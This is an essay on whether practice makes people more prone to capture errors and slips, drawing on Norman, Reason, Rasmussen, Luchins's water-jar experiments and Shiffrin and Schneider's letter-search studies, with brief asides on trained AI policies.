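# Skill, automaticity and capture errors: whether more practice makes familiar routines misfire

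## What capture errors are and how they differ from mistakes

A capture error occurs when a well-practised routine replaces an action the person meant to perform. William James wrote in 1890 of absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Psychologists who study human error tend to treat such cases as a by-product of skill. Practice lets people perform a sequence with little attention, so the sequence can also run when they don't intend it. One could infer that experts, who have practised most, make more errors of this kind than beginners do, even though they make fewer errors of knowledge. AI systems also acquire their behaviour through long repetition, which raises the question of whether further training commits them to routines that fail once circumstances change.

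In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1981) gave a standard example. He imagined leaving his university by car, intending to stop at a fish store. The way to the store is the same as the way home except for one turn-off. He misses the turn-off and arrives home without any fish.

The driver's intention to buy fish is sound, and he never gives it up. The first stretch of road belongs to both trips, so everything he does there is correct and nothing could warn him. At the choice point, the junction where the two routes part, he needs to think for a moment about what he is supposed to be doing, but he is talking to a passenger and doesn't. Because he has driven home far more often than to the store, he automatically takes the next turn of that stronger routine.

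A forgotten intention looks different when no stronger routine takes over. One of Norman's informants, for example, stood staring into an open refrigerator, wondering why he was there. If the two routes had shared no steps, the driver would have been on an unfamiliar road from the start, with the errand in mind. Norman's later book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), therefore advises designers to avoid procedures that begin with the same steps and then diverge. Capture also runs mostly toward the stronger routine, so drivers heading home seldom end up at the fish store by mistake.

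### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Norman and the British psychologist James Reason developed a general classification of errors. In a book chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by how they relate to the person's intention. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, it was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but did not achieve its goal, the plan was probably at fault.

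A slip is an action that departs from what the person intended, although the intention was right. A driver who sets out for the store but ends up at home has made a slip. A lapse is a failure of memory, in which the person forgets an intended step or the intention itself. If the driver reached the store but forgot the lemons he meant to buy, that would be a lapse. A mistake is an action carried out as intended but based on a wrong plan. If the driver went to the store believing it was open when it was closed, he would have made a mistake, even if he drove there faultlessly.

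Slips, lapses and mistakes can overlap. *The Design of Everyday Things* describes capture errors as partly lapses, because the person has to forget the intended action before the routine can take over. Under Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a failure of execution is a slip or lapse whether or not the plan was good, so one event can contain both a slip and a mistake.

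The same observed behavior often fits several of these descriptions. The man who drives home without the fish may have changed his mind, which is not an error, or he may wrongly believe there is fish in the freezer, which is a mistake. Similarly, a patient's chart alone might show only that a dose was wrong, whether the cause was a slip or a mistake. In one of Reason's examples, a physician slips and writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. In another, a junior doctor makes a mistake by failing to adjust a dose because he or she does not know that kidney disease requires it.

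Reason also describes a 1982 bus accident in Wales. A driver took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and the bus lost its top deck under a low railway bridge. Six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Without that testimony, an investigator could just as well have supposed that he knew what he was driving but misjudged the height of the bridge.

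Norman analysed only slips that the person who made them or an onlooker had written down immediately, and he tried to find out the person's thoughts at the time and how the error came to light. Several collections he borrowed from others, including a large one of pilot errors, did not meet that standard. Even a good record can leave the classification open to judgement. For example, one person picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman classifies this as a misreading of the situation but adds that a capture error would also explain it.

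Capture errors are only one kind of slip. Throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket is also a slip, but it need not involve a stronger routine. Norman traces it to a vague idea of the target, something like "a large enough container". Reason calls slips of the capture kind "strong habit intrusions" and puts them at roughly 40 per cent of all absent-minded slips. This figure is best treated as rough. Norman had looked through about 1,000 incidents but declined to give percentages because observers are selective in what they record. If Reason's figure is even approximately right, most slips have other causes, so a finding that experts slip more (or less) than novices does not show that they make more (or fewer) capture errors.

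Capture depends on more than how much practice a routine has had. Norman reports that while counting pages at a copying machine, he found himself going from ten to jack, queen and king because he had recently been playing cards. He had presumably counted past ten in the ordinary way far more often in his life, so recent use seems to have caused the slip. Any study that compares people by years of experience will not measure this effect.

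### Three levels of control

Whether a routine can capture someone depends first on how that person is controlling the task. In a 1983 paper on models of human performance, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of control. Under skill-based control, a person forms an intention and then runs a practised routine as one smooth pattern, without conscious attention. Under rule-based control, they apply a stored if-then rule, which they can usually report. Under knowledge-based control, they have no ready rule and must reason from an understanding of how the system works, testing possible plans in their head or by trial and error.

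A learner turning at a junction in a manual car works through a recited rule about mirror, signal, brake and clutch, and every item takes some attention. If the car stalls halfway through, the learner may have no rule for that and has to think out what the engine and clutch are doing. An experienced driver decides to turn and does so without working through the steps, and afterwards may well not know which foot moved first. Typing is similar. *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill* (Kim, 2021), an interview with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, introduces the subject with typists who can hit the right keys but may be unable to say where they are.

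Experts still leave the skill-based level when a situation requires it. An experienced driver goes back to following a rule when he sees a diversion sign, and back to reasoning when he meets a flooded road in a strange town. Rasmussen stresses that the levels interact, and that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based performance is indistinct and shifts with training and attention. A driver can also adjust a routine while it continues, with a conscious thought such as "be careful now, the road is slippery".

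Slips belong mainly to skill-based control and mistakes to the other two levels, and Reason later built a model of error on this correspondence. Part of the claim about experts is true almost by definition, since a newcomer who has no routine for the drive home cannot fall into it and forget the fish. But that doesn't tell us how many slips experts make. Practice creates the routine that can intrude, while also freeing attention that the driver could use to remember the fish, and we need evidence to tell which effect is larger.

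### What automaticity consists of

Automaticity usually means that a practised behaviour runs quickly, with little attention and little deliberate control. Researchers measure these features in different ways. To test how much attention a behaviour needs, they add a second task, such as counting backwards from 100 in sevens, and check whether performance on either task declines. Automatic behaviour can also be hard to stop or redirect, as when someone driving abroad, with the steering wheel on the other side of the car, reaches toward the door to change gear. People may also have little awareness of what they are doing or how they do it.

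Classical theories expected most of these features to appear together. According to *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*, attention and task demands alter supposedly automatic processes so often that it is hard to find one that meets all the criteria.

In *The multiple effects of practice*, Haith and Krakauer (2018) give reasons why speed, ease and inflexibility should often occur together and why they might occur separately. Choosing an action takes computation, but a person who faces the same choice repeatedly can store the answer. Haith and Krakauer call this caching, after the fast memory in a computer. Looking up a stored answer is quicker and less tiring than working it out again, but the answer becomes outdated when the task changes. If practice has stored one direct link from a cue to a response, all three features should appear together.

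Most tasks, however, have intermediate steps. A driver who sees a red light forms the goal of stopping, and that goal leads to pressing the brake pedal. If practice has cached only the link from light to goal, the driver could manage a car with its pedals swapped, but would keep stopping at red even if the law changed and green meant stop. A driver who had cached only the link from goal to pedal would adapt to the new law but press the wrong pedal in the altered car. Both might brake equally fast under ordinary conditions, so a speed test would not show which change would cause each driver to make errors.

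There is some evidence that the features of automaticity do not always occur together. In *Two facets of automaticity*, Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty measured how fluent people's practised movements had become, based on speed and consistency of timing, and how habitually the same people responded once the outcome of the action had lost its value. Across five datasets with a total of 1,065 people, those who moved more fluently responded less habitually. This comparison between individuals doesn't show how extra practice affects any one of them, and persisting for a worthless reward is not quite the same as missing a turn. Still, the result makes it hard to infer from a smooth performance that the performer is prone to habit. Practice may even counter habit. *Practice makes better?*, a paper on a colour-naming task, describes practice as able to increase either automaticity or cognitive control.

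*The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans* (Du, Krakauer and Haith, 2022) draws a distinction that applies to Norman's fish store example. Driving the same route from home to work each morning is a habit, according to the paper, whereas driving the car is a skill. Norman's driver is captured by the habitual route. A racing driver who has just moved to the town is highly skilled but has no habitual route home, while a mediocre driver who has commuted for ten years is fully exposed to this error. "Expert" can therefore mean someone who is good at the task in general or someone who has repeated one particular sequence many times, and years in a job don't reliably show which of these a study has measured. The paper uses the term "slip-of-action" for the kind of habit closest to a capture error, such as tapping the place on a phone screen where an icon used to be.

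The idea of a stored answer also applies to machines. In AI, a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training repeatedly adjusts that network to favor actions that earned reward or matched given examples. A policy does not have to contain a separate record of what its designers wanted, so a trained agent can fail in a way that resembles a capture error without departing from an intention of its own.

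### More slips than whom, and counted how?

*The Design of Everyday Things* makes the popular claim that slips tend to occur more often in skilled people than in novices, and that capture errors are more common among experienced people. It gives no figures for either statement. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled", which is a weaker claim because a penalty can be small. The popular claim can be read in at least four ways, and someone could consistently accept one and reject the others.

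1. Experts make more slips in total, say over a year. Diaries and incident reports bear on this, although an expert may simply do the task more often. Everyday life does not obviously favour the claim. Reason notes that slips and lapses, other than failures to retrieve a word or name, are more frequent in the young, who have had fewer years to practise their routines. He suggests that older people rely more on lists and other reminders.

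2. Experts make more slips per opportunity. The error rate per opportunity is the number of errors of one kind divided by the occasions on which that kind could have occurred. To estimate it, a researcher has to observe beginners and experts on comparable work and count the uneventful occasions too. Collections of slips leave out all the trips on which the driver remembered the fish.

3. Slips make up a larger share of experts' errors. This can be true even if experts slip less than novices do, provided that their mistakes fall faster still. A classified sample of errors from each group is enough to test it.

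4. Experts slip more only when circumstances change, so that a familiar setting calls for an unfamiliar action. Reason lists a change of goal and a change in local conditions among the situations that invite strong habit intrusions. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give people different amounts of practice and then alter the task, and researchers can run the same kind of test on an AI policy.

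Testing whether practice makes a familiar routine misfire requires measuring how often it misfires per opportunity, especially when something has changed. The share of errors that are slips is probably easier to obtain, but it can rise even as experts improve in every respect.

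## Before 1982: how practice came to be seen as a source of error

### What practice takes out of conscious control

Early psychologists valued practice mainly because it makes actions easier. In *The Principles of Psychology*, James wrote that habit makes movements simpler, more accurate and less tiring, and reduces the conscious attention they need. A beginner at the piano uses the hand, the forearm and even the head to press a key, while a trained player moves only a finger. James advised people to turn as many useful actions as possible into habits early on, to free their minds for other work.

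He explained the saving with a chain of movements, A to G. Someone learning the chain has to choose each movement over several wrong ones that come to mind, and checks the result before going on. After enough repetition, the bodily sensation of completing A sets off B, the sensation of B sets off C, and so on. The person then only has to decide to start.

So B can follow A even when the person wanted to do something else. Besides the diner who undresses and gets into bed, James described people who wind their watches when they take off a waistcoat in the daytime, or take out their own latchkey on a friend's doorstep. On a visit to Paris after ten years away, James found himself in the street where he had once gone to school. Lost in thought, he came to himself on the stairs of the house, many streets away, where he had lived while at school. He had gone to that school for only one winter,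 so the familiar street was apparently enough to set him on his old route without recent use or a lifetime of repetition.

James also described practice preventing errors. Violin pupils learn to keep the right elbow down by holding a book under that arm. Beginners drop the book when they become absorbed in the notes, but after practice they never drop it, however absorbed they are. The violinist and the diner are both distracted, and practice has opposite effects on them because the violinist wants the habitual action and the diner wants a different one. James did not ask which situation is more common, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

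William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter applied a similar idea to a skilled trade in two studies of telegraph operators, published in 1897 and 1899. The second was titled *The Acquisition of a Hierarchy of Habits*. A learner receiving Morse code listens for separate letters. With practice the operator begins to hear words, and an expert follows phrases and sentences with little thought for the code. On Bryan and Harter's account, the lower habits have to become automatic before the higher ones can develop fully, since an operator who is still working out letters has no attention left for the meaning. Experts gain speed and range but lose some control over detail, because they no longer choose the small steps one by one. Bryan and Harter were studying how operators improve, though, and the loss would matter only when one of those steps was wrong for the occasion.

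### Luchins's water jars

In 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments with arithmetic puzzles that gave much better evidence that practice can mislead. According to Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951), the experiments grew out of unpublished work that Zener and Duncker did in Berlin between 1925 and 1930.

The solver has three unmarked jars and unlimited water, and must measure out a given quantity. In the first practice problem, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, pours from it to fill A, leaving 106, and then pours from it to fill C twice, leaving 100. The formula is B − A − 2C, and it also solves the next four practice problems.

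The next two problems are tests that can be solved by the formula or by a shortcut. In one, jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The formula works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does filling A and pouring off enough to fill C once. After these comes a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The formula gives 42, so the solver has to use A − C. Luchins called this an extinction problem because he meant it to break the habit. Two more problems that allow both methods then test whether the habit was broken.

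*Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) reprinted the results of 79 Brooklyn College students from the 1942 experiments. The students used the long method in 82 per cent of their solutions to the first two test problems. On the extinction problem, 56 per cent failed within the two and a half minutes allowed. After that problem, the long method still accounted for 64 per cent of solutions to the last two. This pattern is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. A familiar method comes to mind first and keeps the solver from finding a better one, or the only one that works.

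The 79 students were those who had solved the last two practice problems by the formula. Both problems have other solutions, so the selection leaves out people who had already departed from the routine, and the percentages probably overstate the effect in an ordinary class. Shulman quotes one of Luchins's studies of college freshmen in which 77 per cent used the long method, which suggests the overstatement isn't large.

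People without the practice do much better. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, randomly assigned American undergraduates different numbers of practice problems, then gave them all the same test problems. Of those who had no practice, 76 per cent used the short method on both of the first two test problems, and only 5 per cent failed the extinction problem. That 5 per cent is not directly comparable with Luchins's 56 per cent, because the two groups of students were nearly seventy years apart. Crooks and McNeil also had a group that solved five practice problems, as Luchins's students did. Only 27 per cent of this group used the short method on both test problems, but all of them solved the extinction problem. The groups were small (81 students across six conditions), but five practice problems seem to have changed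 which method these students chose without stopping them from finding another when they had to.

Choosing the long method may not be an error. Shulman objected that a practised solver can apply the formula in a few seconds and would probably lose time by looking for a shortcut. On that view, many of the 82 per cent were being sensible. The objection does not apply to failures on the extinction problem, where the formula gives the wrong amount of water, so those failures are Luchins's most relevant evidence here.

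Failures on the extinction problem are also the result that has varied most. For their 1996 report, Luchins and Luchins repeated the task and selected 54 students by the same criterion as the original 79. The long method still made up 56 per cent of solutions to the first two test problems, but only 14 per cent of the students failed the extinction problem. They suggested that the newer sample contained more students of mathematics and engineering, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that students had become less inclined to trust whatever method a teacher shows them. If the last suggestion is right, some of the 1942 effect was deference to the experimenter rather than habit. Time pressure may also have contributed. In two groups of 18 who worked on paper, one student failed the extinction problem with 150 seconds allowed and four failed with 100 seconds, though the groups came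 from different colleges.

Luchins thought repetition had blinded the solvers to the problem in front of them. In a 1950 abstract reproduced by the software supplier Psychology Software Tools, he and Edith Luchins described cases in which "the habit masters the individual" and reported that most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had failed. In one attempt, they replaced the written numbers with real jars and liquid, but according to Shulman this helped little.

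None of this is a capture error, because a student who writes down B − A − 2C meant to write it. A wrong answer is therefore a mistake. Luchins's students also did not become experts after five problems, and later studies of chess players examined whether real expertise makes people rigid in this way. Luchins even held that practice problems after the first made no difference, which would mean the effect came more from precedent than from practice. Crooks and McNeil point out that he offered no systematic evidence for this claim, and their own results went against it.

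### Reversing a trained search

In a more direct test, the psychologists Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider trained four people to search for letters until they could do it almost without effort, then swapped the letters to look for with the letters to ignore (*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, 1977).

At the start of each trial, the participant saw four consonants to look for. Twenty brief displays of two letters each followed in quick succession, and the participant had to respond on seeing any of the four consonants. For two participants, the targets always came from the first half of the alphabet (B, C, D, F, G, H, J, K, L) and the distractors, the letters to ignore, always came from the second half (Q, R, S, T, V, W, X, Y, Z). For the other two, the sets were reversed. During this training, therefore, no letter was a target on one trial and a distractor on another.

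Each display lasted 200 milliseconds for the first 1,500 trials. The share of targets that participants detected rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, while false alarms fell from about 12 per cent to 3. Shiffrin and Schneider then shortened the displays to 120 milliseconds for another 600 trials, and by the end participants were still detecting about 82 per cent of targets. They estimated from earlier experiments that someone searching deliberately, letter by letter, would have needed displays of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well. Consistent with this, participants reported that they rehearsed the four letters intently for about the first 600 trials and later merely glanced at them.

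After these 2,100 trials Shiffrin and Schneider made the swap, told the participants about it and went back to the slower displays. The hit rate dropped well below its level on the first day, when the participants had no practice. They now took about 2,100 trials to reach 90 per cent, compared with about 900 in the original training. The participants reported trying various approaches before going back to rehearsing the letters, as they had done at the beginning.

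After the swap, the participants did worse than they had on the first day, which shows that the training was actively getting in the way. If it had merely become useless, they should have performed like beginners, or perhaps slightly better, since they now knew the displays, the timing and the response. Differences in talent or occupation between novices and experts can't explain the drop, because each person was compared with his or her own earlier performance. The participants also knew about the swap, so they had not simply failed to notice that the task had changed.

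Shiffrin and Schneider proposed that practice had trained participants to attend automatically to the old targets. When those letters became distractors, they still drew attention and disrupted the deliberate search. Shiffrin and Schneider reported that a further experiment confirmed this. They could not tell whether relearning took so long because participants had to unlearn their automatic attention to the old targets, because they had learned to suppress the letters that were now targets, or both.

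The type of practice mattered as well as the amount. In earlier experiments, Shiffrin and Schneider had also made the same letters targets on some trials and distractors on others. People's accuracy then continued to depend heavily on how many letters they had to look for and look through, which is a sign of deliberate search. When the roles stayed fixed, the number of letters hardly mattered. So consistent practice seems to produce automatic detection, and with it the trouble after a reversal.

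The experiment resembles slips more closely than the water-jar problems do. When a participant's attention goes to a Q that he or she is trying to ignore, practice has caused something unintended. But the reported failures are mostly missed targets, not intrusions of a whole familiar action. The change was also extreme, since it reversed the role of every letter, while everyday changes usually leave most of a routine correct. Shiffrin and Schneider also did not vary the length of the initial training. They remarked that the harm might depend on the amount of overtraining, and that 2,100 trials might not have been enough for the harm to reach full strength. Their result shows that practice can hurt performance after a change, but not whether more practice would hurt it more.

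### Slips as the price of automatic action

While Shiffrin and Schneider were working with letters, James Reason was collecting errors from daily life. In a later chapter, *From little slips to big disasters*, he recalled making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s when his cat began clamouring for food. He opened a tin and put a large spoonful of cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the error was quite orderly. Both tasks were routine and involved a spoon and a container, and he had even flicked the spoon, which is necessary for sticky cat food but not for dry tea.

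From the mid-1970s, Reason and his colleagues asked volunteers to keep diaries of such incidents. The volunteers slipped mostly in kitchens, bathrooms, offices and other familiar places, during tasks they rated as frequent, recent and largely automatic. Usually something else had taken their attention at a point where the task could continue in more than one way. Strong habit intrusions were by far the largest category, which Reason put at about 40 per cent of slips. A slip counted as one only if it was an intact, well-organised sequence that recognisably belonged to another activity. The volunteers consistently rated that other activity as frequent and recent too, and as sharing places, movements or objects with what they had meant to do.

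The remaining slips included blends of two tasks, as when a man who had just put down the telephone held out his hand to visitors and said "Smith speaking". People also lost their place in a sequence, sometimes because they were paying too much attention rather than too little. Someone who stops in the middle of an automatic task to check their progress may misjudge it, and then repeat or skip a step.

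Reason set out his explanation in a 1979 chapter called "Actions not as planned", which Norman quotes. Reason argued that the more often and the more recently someone has successfully performed a sequence of movements, the more likely they are to perform it unintentionally, particularly when their mind is on something else. He later described part of attention as constantly holding back practised routines that the present plan doesn't call for. When a conversation or a worry takes up that attention, this restraint tends to fail.

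On this account, slips are a side effect of automatic action, because a driver sometimes has to hold back the same routine that spares his attention. The argument is plausible, and it explains why skilled people make such slips at all. But we can't tell from it how large the side effect is, because Reason measured neither how much practice strengthens the routine nor how much attention practice frees for restraining it.

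Norman's 1981 paper turned these ideas into a more explicit theory. He assumed that people store actions as schemas, units of knowledge that can direct a movement or a sequence of movements. A schema starts to run when it is active enough and the situation matches its starting conditions closely enough. A more active schema needs a less exact match, and a closer match requires less activation. A person performing a skilled action has to specify only the top level, such as "drive home", and the lower-level schemas carry out the rest largely by themselves, except at critical choice points. This theory is close to Bryan and Harter's hierarchy, but it also explains how actions fail.

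Capture follows from the trade-off between activation and match, because a strong habit can start when circumstances only partly match its usual ones. Norman quotes an example from Reason in which someone going to get the car out passed through the back porch on the way to the garage and stopped to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. In Norman's own fish store example, the driver has learned the route to the shop only as the route home plus one deviation. If the deviation isn't active enough at the junction, he drives home.

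In the theory, capture depends on how strong one routine is relative to another, not on how skilled the person is. If the driver went to the fish store every day, he would presumably build up a routine for that trip too, and should miss the turn-off less often. More practice at driving home should have the opposite effect, even though it also makes him more experienced.

In a technical report of the previous year, *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) had gone further and linked slips to skill itself. He suspected that, contrary to most people's intuition, slips become more likely as a person becomes more skilled, but he gave no comparison of skilled and unskilled people. He acknowledged that poorly trained people also make slips, when they don't know an action well enough to perform it properly, but set those cases aside as uninteresting because the remedy was obviously better training.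 That was reasonable for studying the mechanism of error, but a comparison of beginners and experts has to include the beginners' slips.

### Why the clustering of slips proves less than it seems to

Most slips in the diaries happen in practised tasks, but this does not mean that practice raises the risk of a slip, because people spend most of their day on practised tasks. Suppose someone performs 900 familiar actions and 100 unfamiliar ones in a day, and makes nine slips in the familiar actions and two in the others. More than 80 per cent of the slips occur in familiar tasks, but the error rate is 1 per cent for familiar actions and 2 per cent for unfamiliar ones. On these invented figures, practice would have halved the risk.

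Nobody in this period seems to have measured the real proportions. James wrote that habit "covers a very large part of life", which is surely right but is an impression. Reason's diarists reported that they frequently performed the tasks in which they slipped, but frequent tasks give people more chances to slip whether or not practice has any effect. A later repetition of Reason's study, *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals* (2007), had 189 volunteers keep diaries for a week and found an average of 6.4 slips each. That figure cannot be converted into an error rate without a count of everything else they did that week.

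Diaries also contain only the slips that people notice. Norman presumed that people catch some slips before an observer could see them, perhaps without being aware of it. Someone who forgets both an intention and the action that belonged to it may notice nothing wrong. In an unfamiliar task, a beginner may mistake a slip for ignorance and not record it. Beginners' slips would then be under-reported, although experts who quickly correct their own errors could bias the diaries the other way. Norman thought that reliable frequencies would require carefully searching video recordings of long stretches of behaviour. Reason later tried to calculate error rates per opportunity.

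The direction of capture is harder to explain by the number of opportunities for error. Suppose Norman's driver goes home 200 times a year and to the fish store 10 times. If every trip were equally likely to turn into the other one, he would mistakenly drive to the fish store 20 times as often as he mistakenly drove home. But in the recorded cases, the frequent routine replaces the rare one. The diarists rated the intruding activities after the event, though, and may have assumed that anything they did without thinking must be a frequent habit. They also rated these activities as recently performed, so the diaries cannot separate the effects of long practice from those of recent use.

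Even so, the asymmetry is decent evidence that repeating a routine makes it more likely to intrude on similar ones. This claim is narrower than Norman's suspicion about skilled people. Each further drive home may make the next fish-store errand slightly more likely to go wrong, while making the drive home itself more reliable. The effect on the driver's total number of slips then depends on how often he has an errand to run.

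## 1983 to 1990: the claim that expertise trades mistakes for slips

Norman's theory covered only slips, so it could not predict how a person's errors as a whole would change with practice. In 1990, Reason published a theory that covered both slips and mistakes. He based it on Rasmussen's three levels of control and used it to make a claim about experts that resembles the popular one but differs in an important way.

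### From levels of control to kinds of error

Rasmussen studied the operators of industrial plants, who mostly do routine work but must also handle faults nobody planned for. Rasmussen's *Human errors* (1982) classified types of behaviour and related them to different mechanisms of error. In the 1983 paper, Rasmussen added that an operator can interpret the same instrument reading differently at each level of control.

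His example is a flow meter on a pipe. An operator holding the flow steady treats the needle as a continuous signal and keeps adjusting the flow to return it to the set point. An operator working by rule treats the reading as a sign that calls for a specific action. If the valve is closed and the meter reads wrongly, for example, the rule is to recalibrate it. If the reading is still wrong, the operator has to think about what in the plant could cause it, such as a leak.

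The recalibration rule has presumably been right most of the time. An operator who trusts it too much will keep recalibrating a working meter while the pipe leaks. This is a mistake rather than a slip, because the operator does what he or she intended, but it comes more from experience than from ignorance.

Rasmussen found a real case in operators' testimony to the US Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. One operator, Frederick, had interpreted a high gauge reading according to the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents designers had anticipated. Another, Faust, recalled that the operators "were still trying to determine which procedure to go by". Rasmussen took this to show how hard it is to stop looking for a rule when there isn't one.

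Rasmussen also thought that errors were the proper test of any model of human performance. Once people have adapted well to a task, their behaviour mostly reflects the task, so many different models will predict it equally well. The models differ in their predictions of how performance will break down. But he warned that it was very difficult to study, by experiment or analysis, how over-learned routines interfere when a situation calls for fresh reasoning. Any claim that practice makes routines misfire depends on evidence of this interference.

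### Reason's error-modelling system

Reason's *Human Error* (1990) introduced the generic error-modelling system (GEMS). According to the summary of its third chapter, *Performance levels and error types*, Reason wanted to join two previously separate areas of research. Psychologists such as Norman had studied slips and lapses, while others had studied faulty judgement and planning.

In GEMS, a person doing a familiar task mostly runs practised routines but occasionally stops for an attentional check. According to Johnson's lecture notes, *GEMS*, the person checks whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. If both are true, the routine continues. If not, the person has a problem to solve and looks for a familiar pattern with a stored rule attached. The person works out a solution from scratch only as a last resort. Reason described people as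 reluctant to do this even when the situation demands it, because it takes so much effort.

Slips therefore occur before the person has noticed any problem, and mistakes occur while he or she is trying to solve one.

For the driver who means to stop at the fish store, the timing of the check matters as much as whether he makes one. He will find nothing wrong if he checks a mile before the turn-off, and by a mile after it he has already made the slip. Reason's list of failures at the skill-based level begins with "double-capture slips", in which something such as the conversation in the car captures the person's attention and then a strong habit captures the action.

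Reason also compared the types of error by what people know about the change that leads to them. In a skill-based error, the person knows about the change but doesn't bring it to mind at the right moment. The driver could have said at any point that he wanted fish. In a rule-based mistake, people know that such a change may come but not when or in what form, and in a knowledge-based mistake they have not prepared for it at all. An investigator can use this comparison to sort errors that look alike from outside, if someone asks the person soon enough what they knew.

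Reason divided mistakes into two kinds because some of them looked rather like slips. JoHo's *Skill based rule based and knowledge based performances*, a student guide to Reason's later book *A Life in Error*, gives the example of an incident at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant. The operators judged the water level above the fuel from the level in the annulus, the outer ring of the reactor vessel. The two levels are usually the same, but this time they differed, and the water had fallen very close to the fuel. An alarm sounded three minutes after the error, but the operators took half an hour to discover it.

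The operators did what they intended, but they acted on a false belief, so their error was a mistake. That belief had been correct nearly every time before, and in this respect the error resembles the driver's. Reason used "strong-but-wrong" for both kinds of error, in which people do what they have often done before instead of what the present situation requires. He classed errors like the one at Oyster Creek as rule-based mistakes and reserved "knowledge-based mistakes" for those people make when they have no ready rule.

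### What Reason claimed about experts

According to JoHo's summary, Reason claimed that the more skilled people are, the more likely their errors are to take the strong-but-wrong form, at either the skill-based or the rule-based level. This fits the comparison of error types in *Human Error*, where Reason described errors at those two levels as largely predictable and knowledge-based errors as variable.

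This claim is about the form experts' errors take, so it can be true even if experts make very few errors of any kind. It also differs from the claim that experts exchange mistakes for slips, because a strong-but-wrong error can be a mistake. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason illustrates the misapplication of a good rule with a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to recognise meningitis. If the doctor treats the child for flu, the treatment goes as planned. Every earlier case of flu has made that diagnosis come more readily to mind. A medical student might have been slower to settle on flu, but would also have been more likely to miss the meningitis for lack of knowledge.

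Practice can also establish a bad rule. Reason mentions a technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster. He had got into the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. More practice would have made this method quicker and easier, but it would not have turned the mistake into a slip, because the method itself was wrong.

According to Reason's theory, expertise should replace varied and unpredictable errors with familiar ones, some of which are slips. He attributed the predictability of these familiar errors to what he called under-specification. When people leave part of a decision open, because of inattention or missing information, the mind fills the gap with a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context.

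A children's riddle illustrates the idea. Someone asks a series of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asks what you call the white of an egg. Most people say "yolk", although they know the yolk is the yellow part. The rhymes have primed the sound, and "yolk" is much more strongly associated with eggs than the correct word, albumen. A person who had never learned the word "yolk" could not make this mistake.

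The diaries and accidents behind the theory contain few comparisons of people at different skill levels, and researchers only began to count the errors of novices and experts on the same tasks in the 1980s. Reason also offered explanations unrelated to practice for why "the best people can make the worst errors". They try out new techniques, and they often supervise others while juggling several tasks, which makes them easy to distract. In aircraft and plant maintenance, managers sometimes take on hands-on jobs to keep up their skills. If a manager with twenty years of experience slips on such a job, the cause could just as well be an interruption or a lack of recent practice as the long experience.

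### Counts, shares and rates

Reason also compares the number of errors with the number of opportunities for them. People may make many skill-based errors, but only on a small proportion of the occasions when they could make one. They make few knowledge-based errors, but on a large proportion of the occasions when they have to reason without a rule.

An unsigned web article, *Human Error Types*, attributes 61 per cent of errors to the skill-based level, 27 per cent to the rule-based level and 11 per cent to the knowledge-based level, and states that the order reverses when errors are measured per opportunity. On these figures, a skill-based step is safer than a knowledge-based one if people perform more than about five and a half times as many skill-based steps as knowledge-based ones. That seems likely in most work, though the percentages are only a rough guide.

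The same reasoning appears in *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* (2002), a study of 99 errors reported by 72 aircraft mechanics. Earlier researchers had sometimes found large numbers of skill-based errors in accidents and incidents. The study's main explanation is that workplaces offer many opportunities for such errors.

An example with invented figures shows how misleading the counts can be. Suppose a novice and an expert work for the same length of time. The novice completes 100 steps and has to think about 40 of them, while the expert completes 300 and has to think about only 10. Assume that errors on deliberate steps are all mistakes and errors on practised steps are all slips.

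| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate steps | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes per deliberate step | 10% | 8% |
| Expected mistakes | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Practised steps | 60 | 290 |
| Slips per practised step | 2% | 1% |
| Expected slips | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Slips as a share of all errors | 23% | 78% |

The expert makes more than twice as many slips as the novice, and slips make up more than three quarters of the expert's errors, compared with less than a quarter of the novice's. But the expert is half as likely to slip on any one practised step. Someone who collected only the errors would see the first two results and might conclude that expertise makes people absent-minded.

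Part of the illusion comes from the two people doing different amounts of work. Over 100 steps with the same mixture, the expert would make about 0.97 slips, slightly fewer than the novice's 1.2. But slips would still account for 78 per cent of the expert's errors, because the expert's mistakes would fall to about 0.27.

An expert whose overall slip rate is half the novice's could still be more prone to capture errors. Suppose circumstances have changed so that the usual action is wrong on 2 of the novice's 60 practised steps and 10 of the expert's 290. If the novice averages 0.2 capture errors on the changed steps and the expert averages 1.5, the rate per opportunity rises from 10 per cent to 15 per cent. Every number in the table can stay the same, provided the expert slips less often on the unchanged steps. A researcher would have to count the changed steps separately to detect this increase,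 and they are rare in ordinary work.

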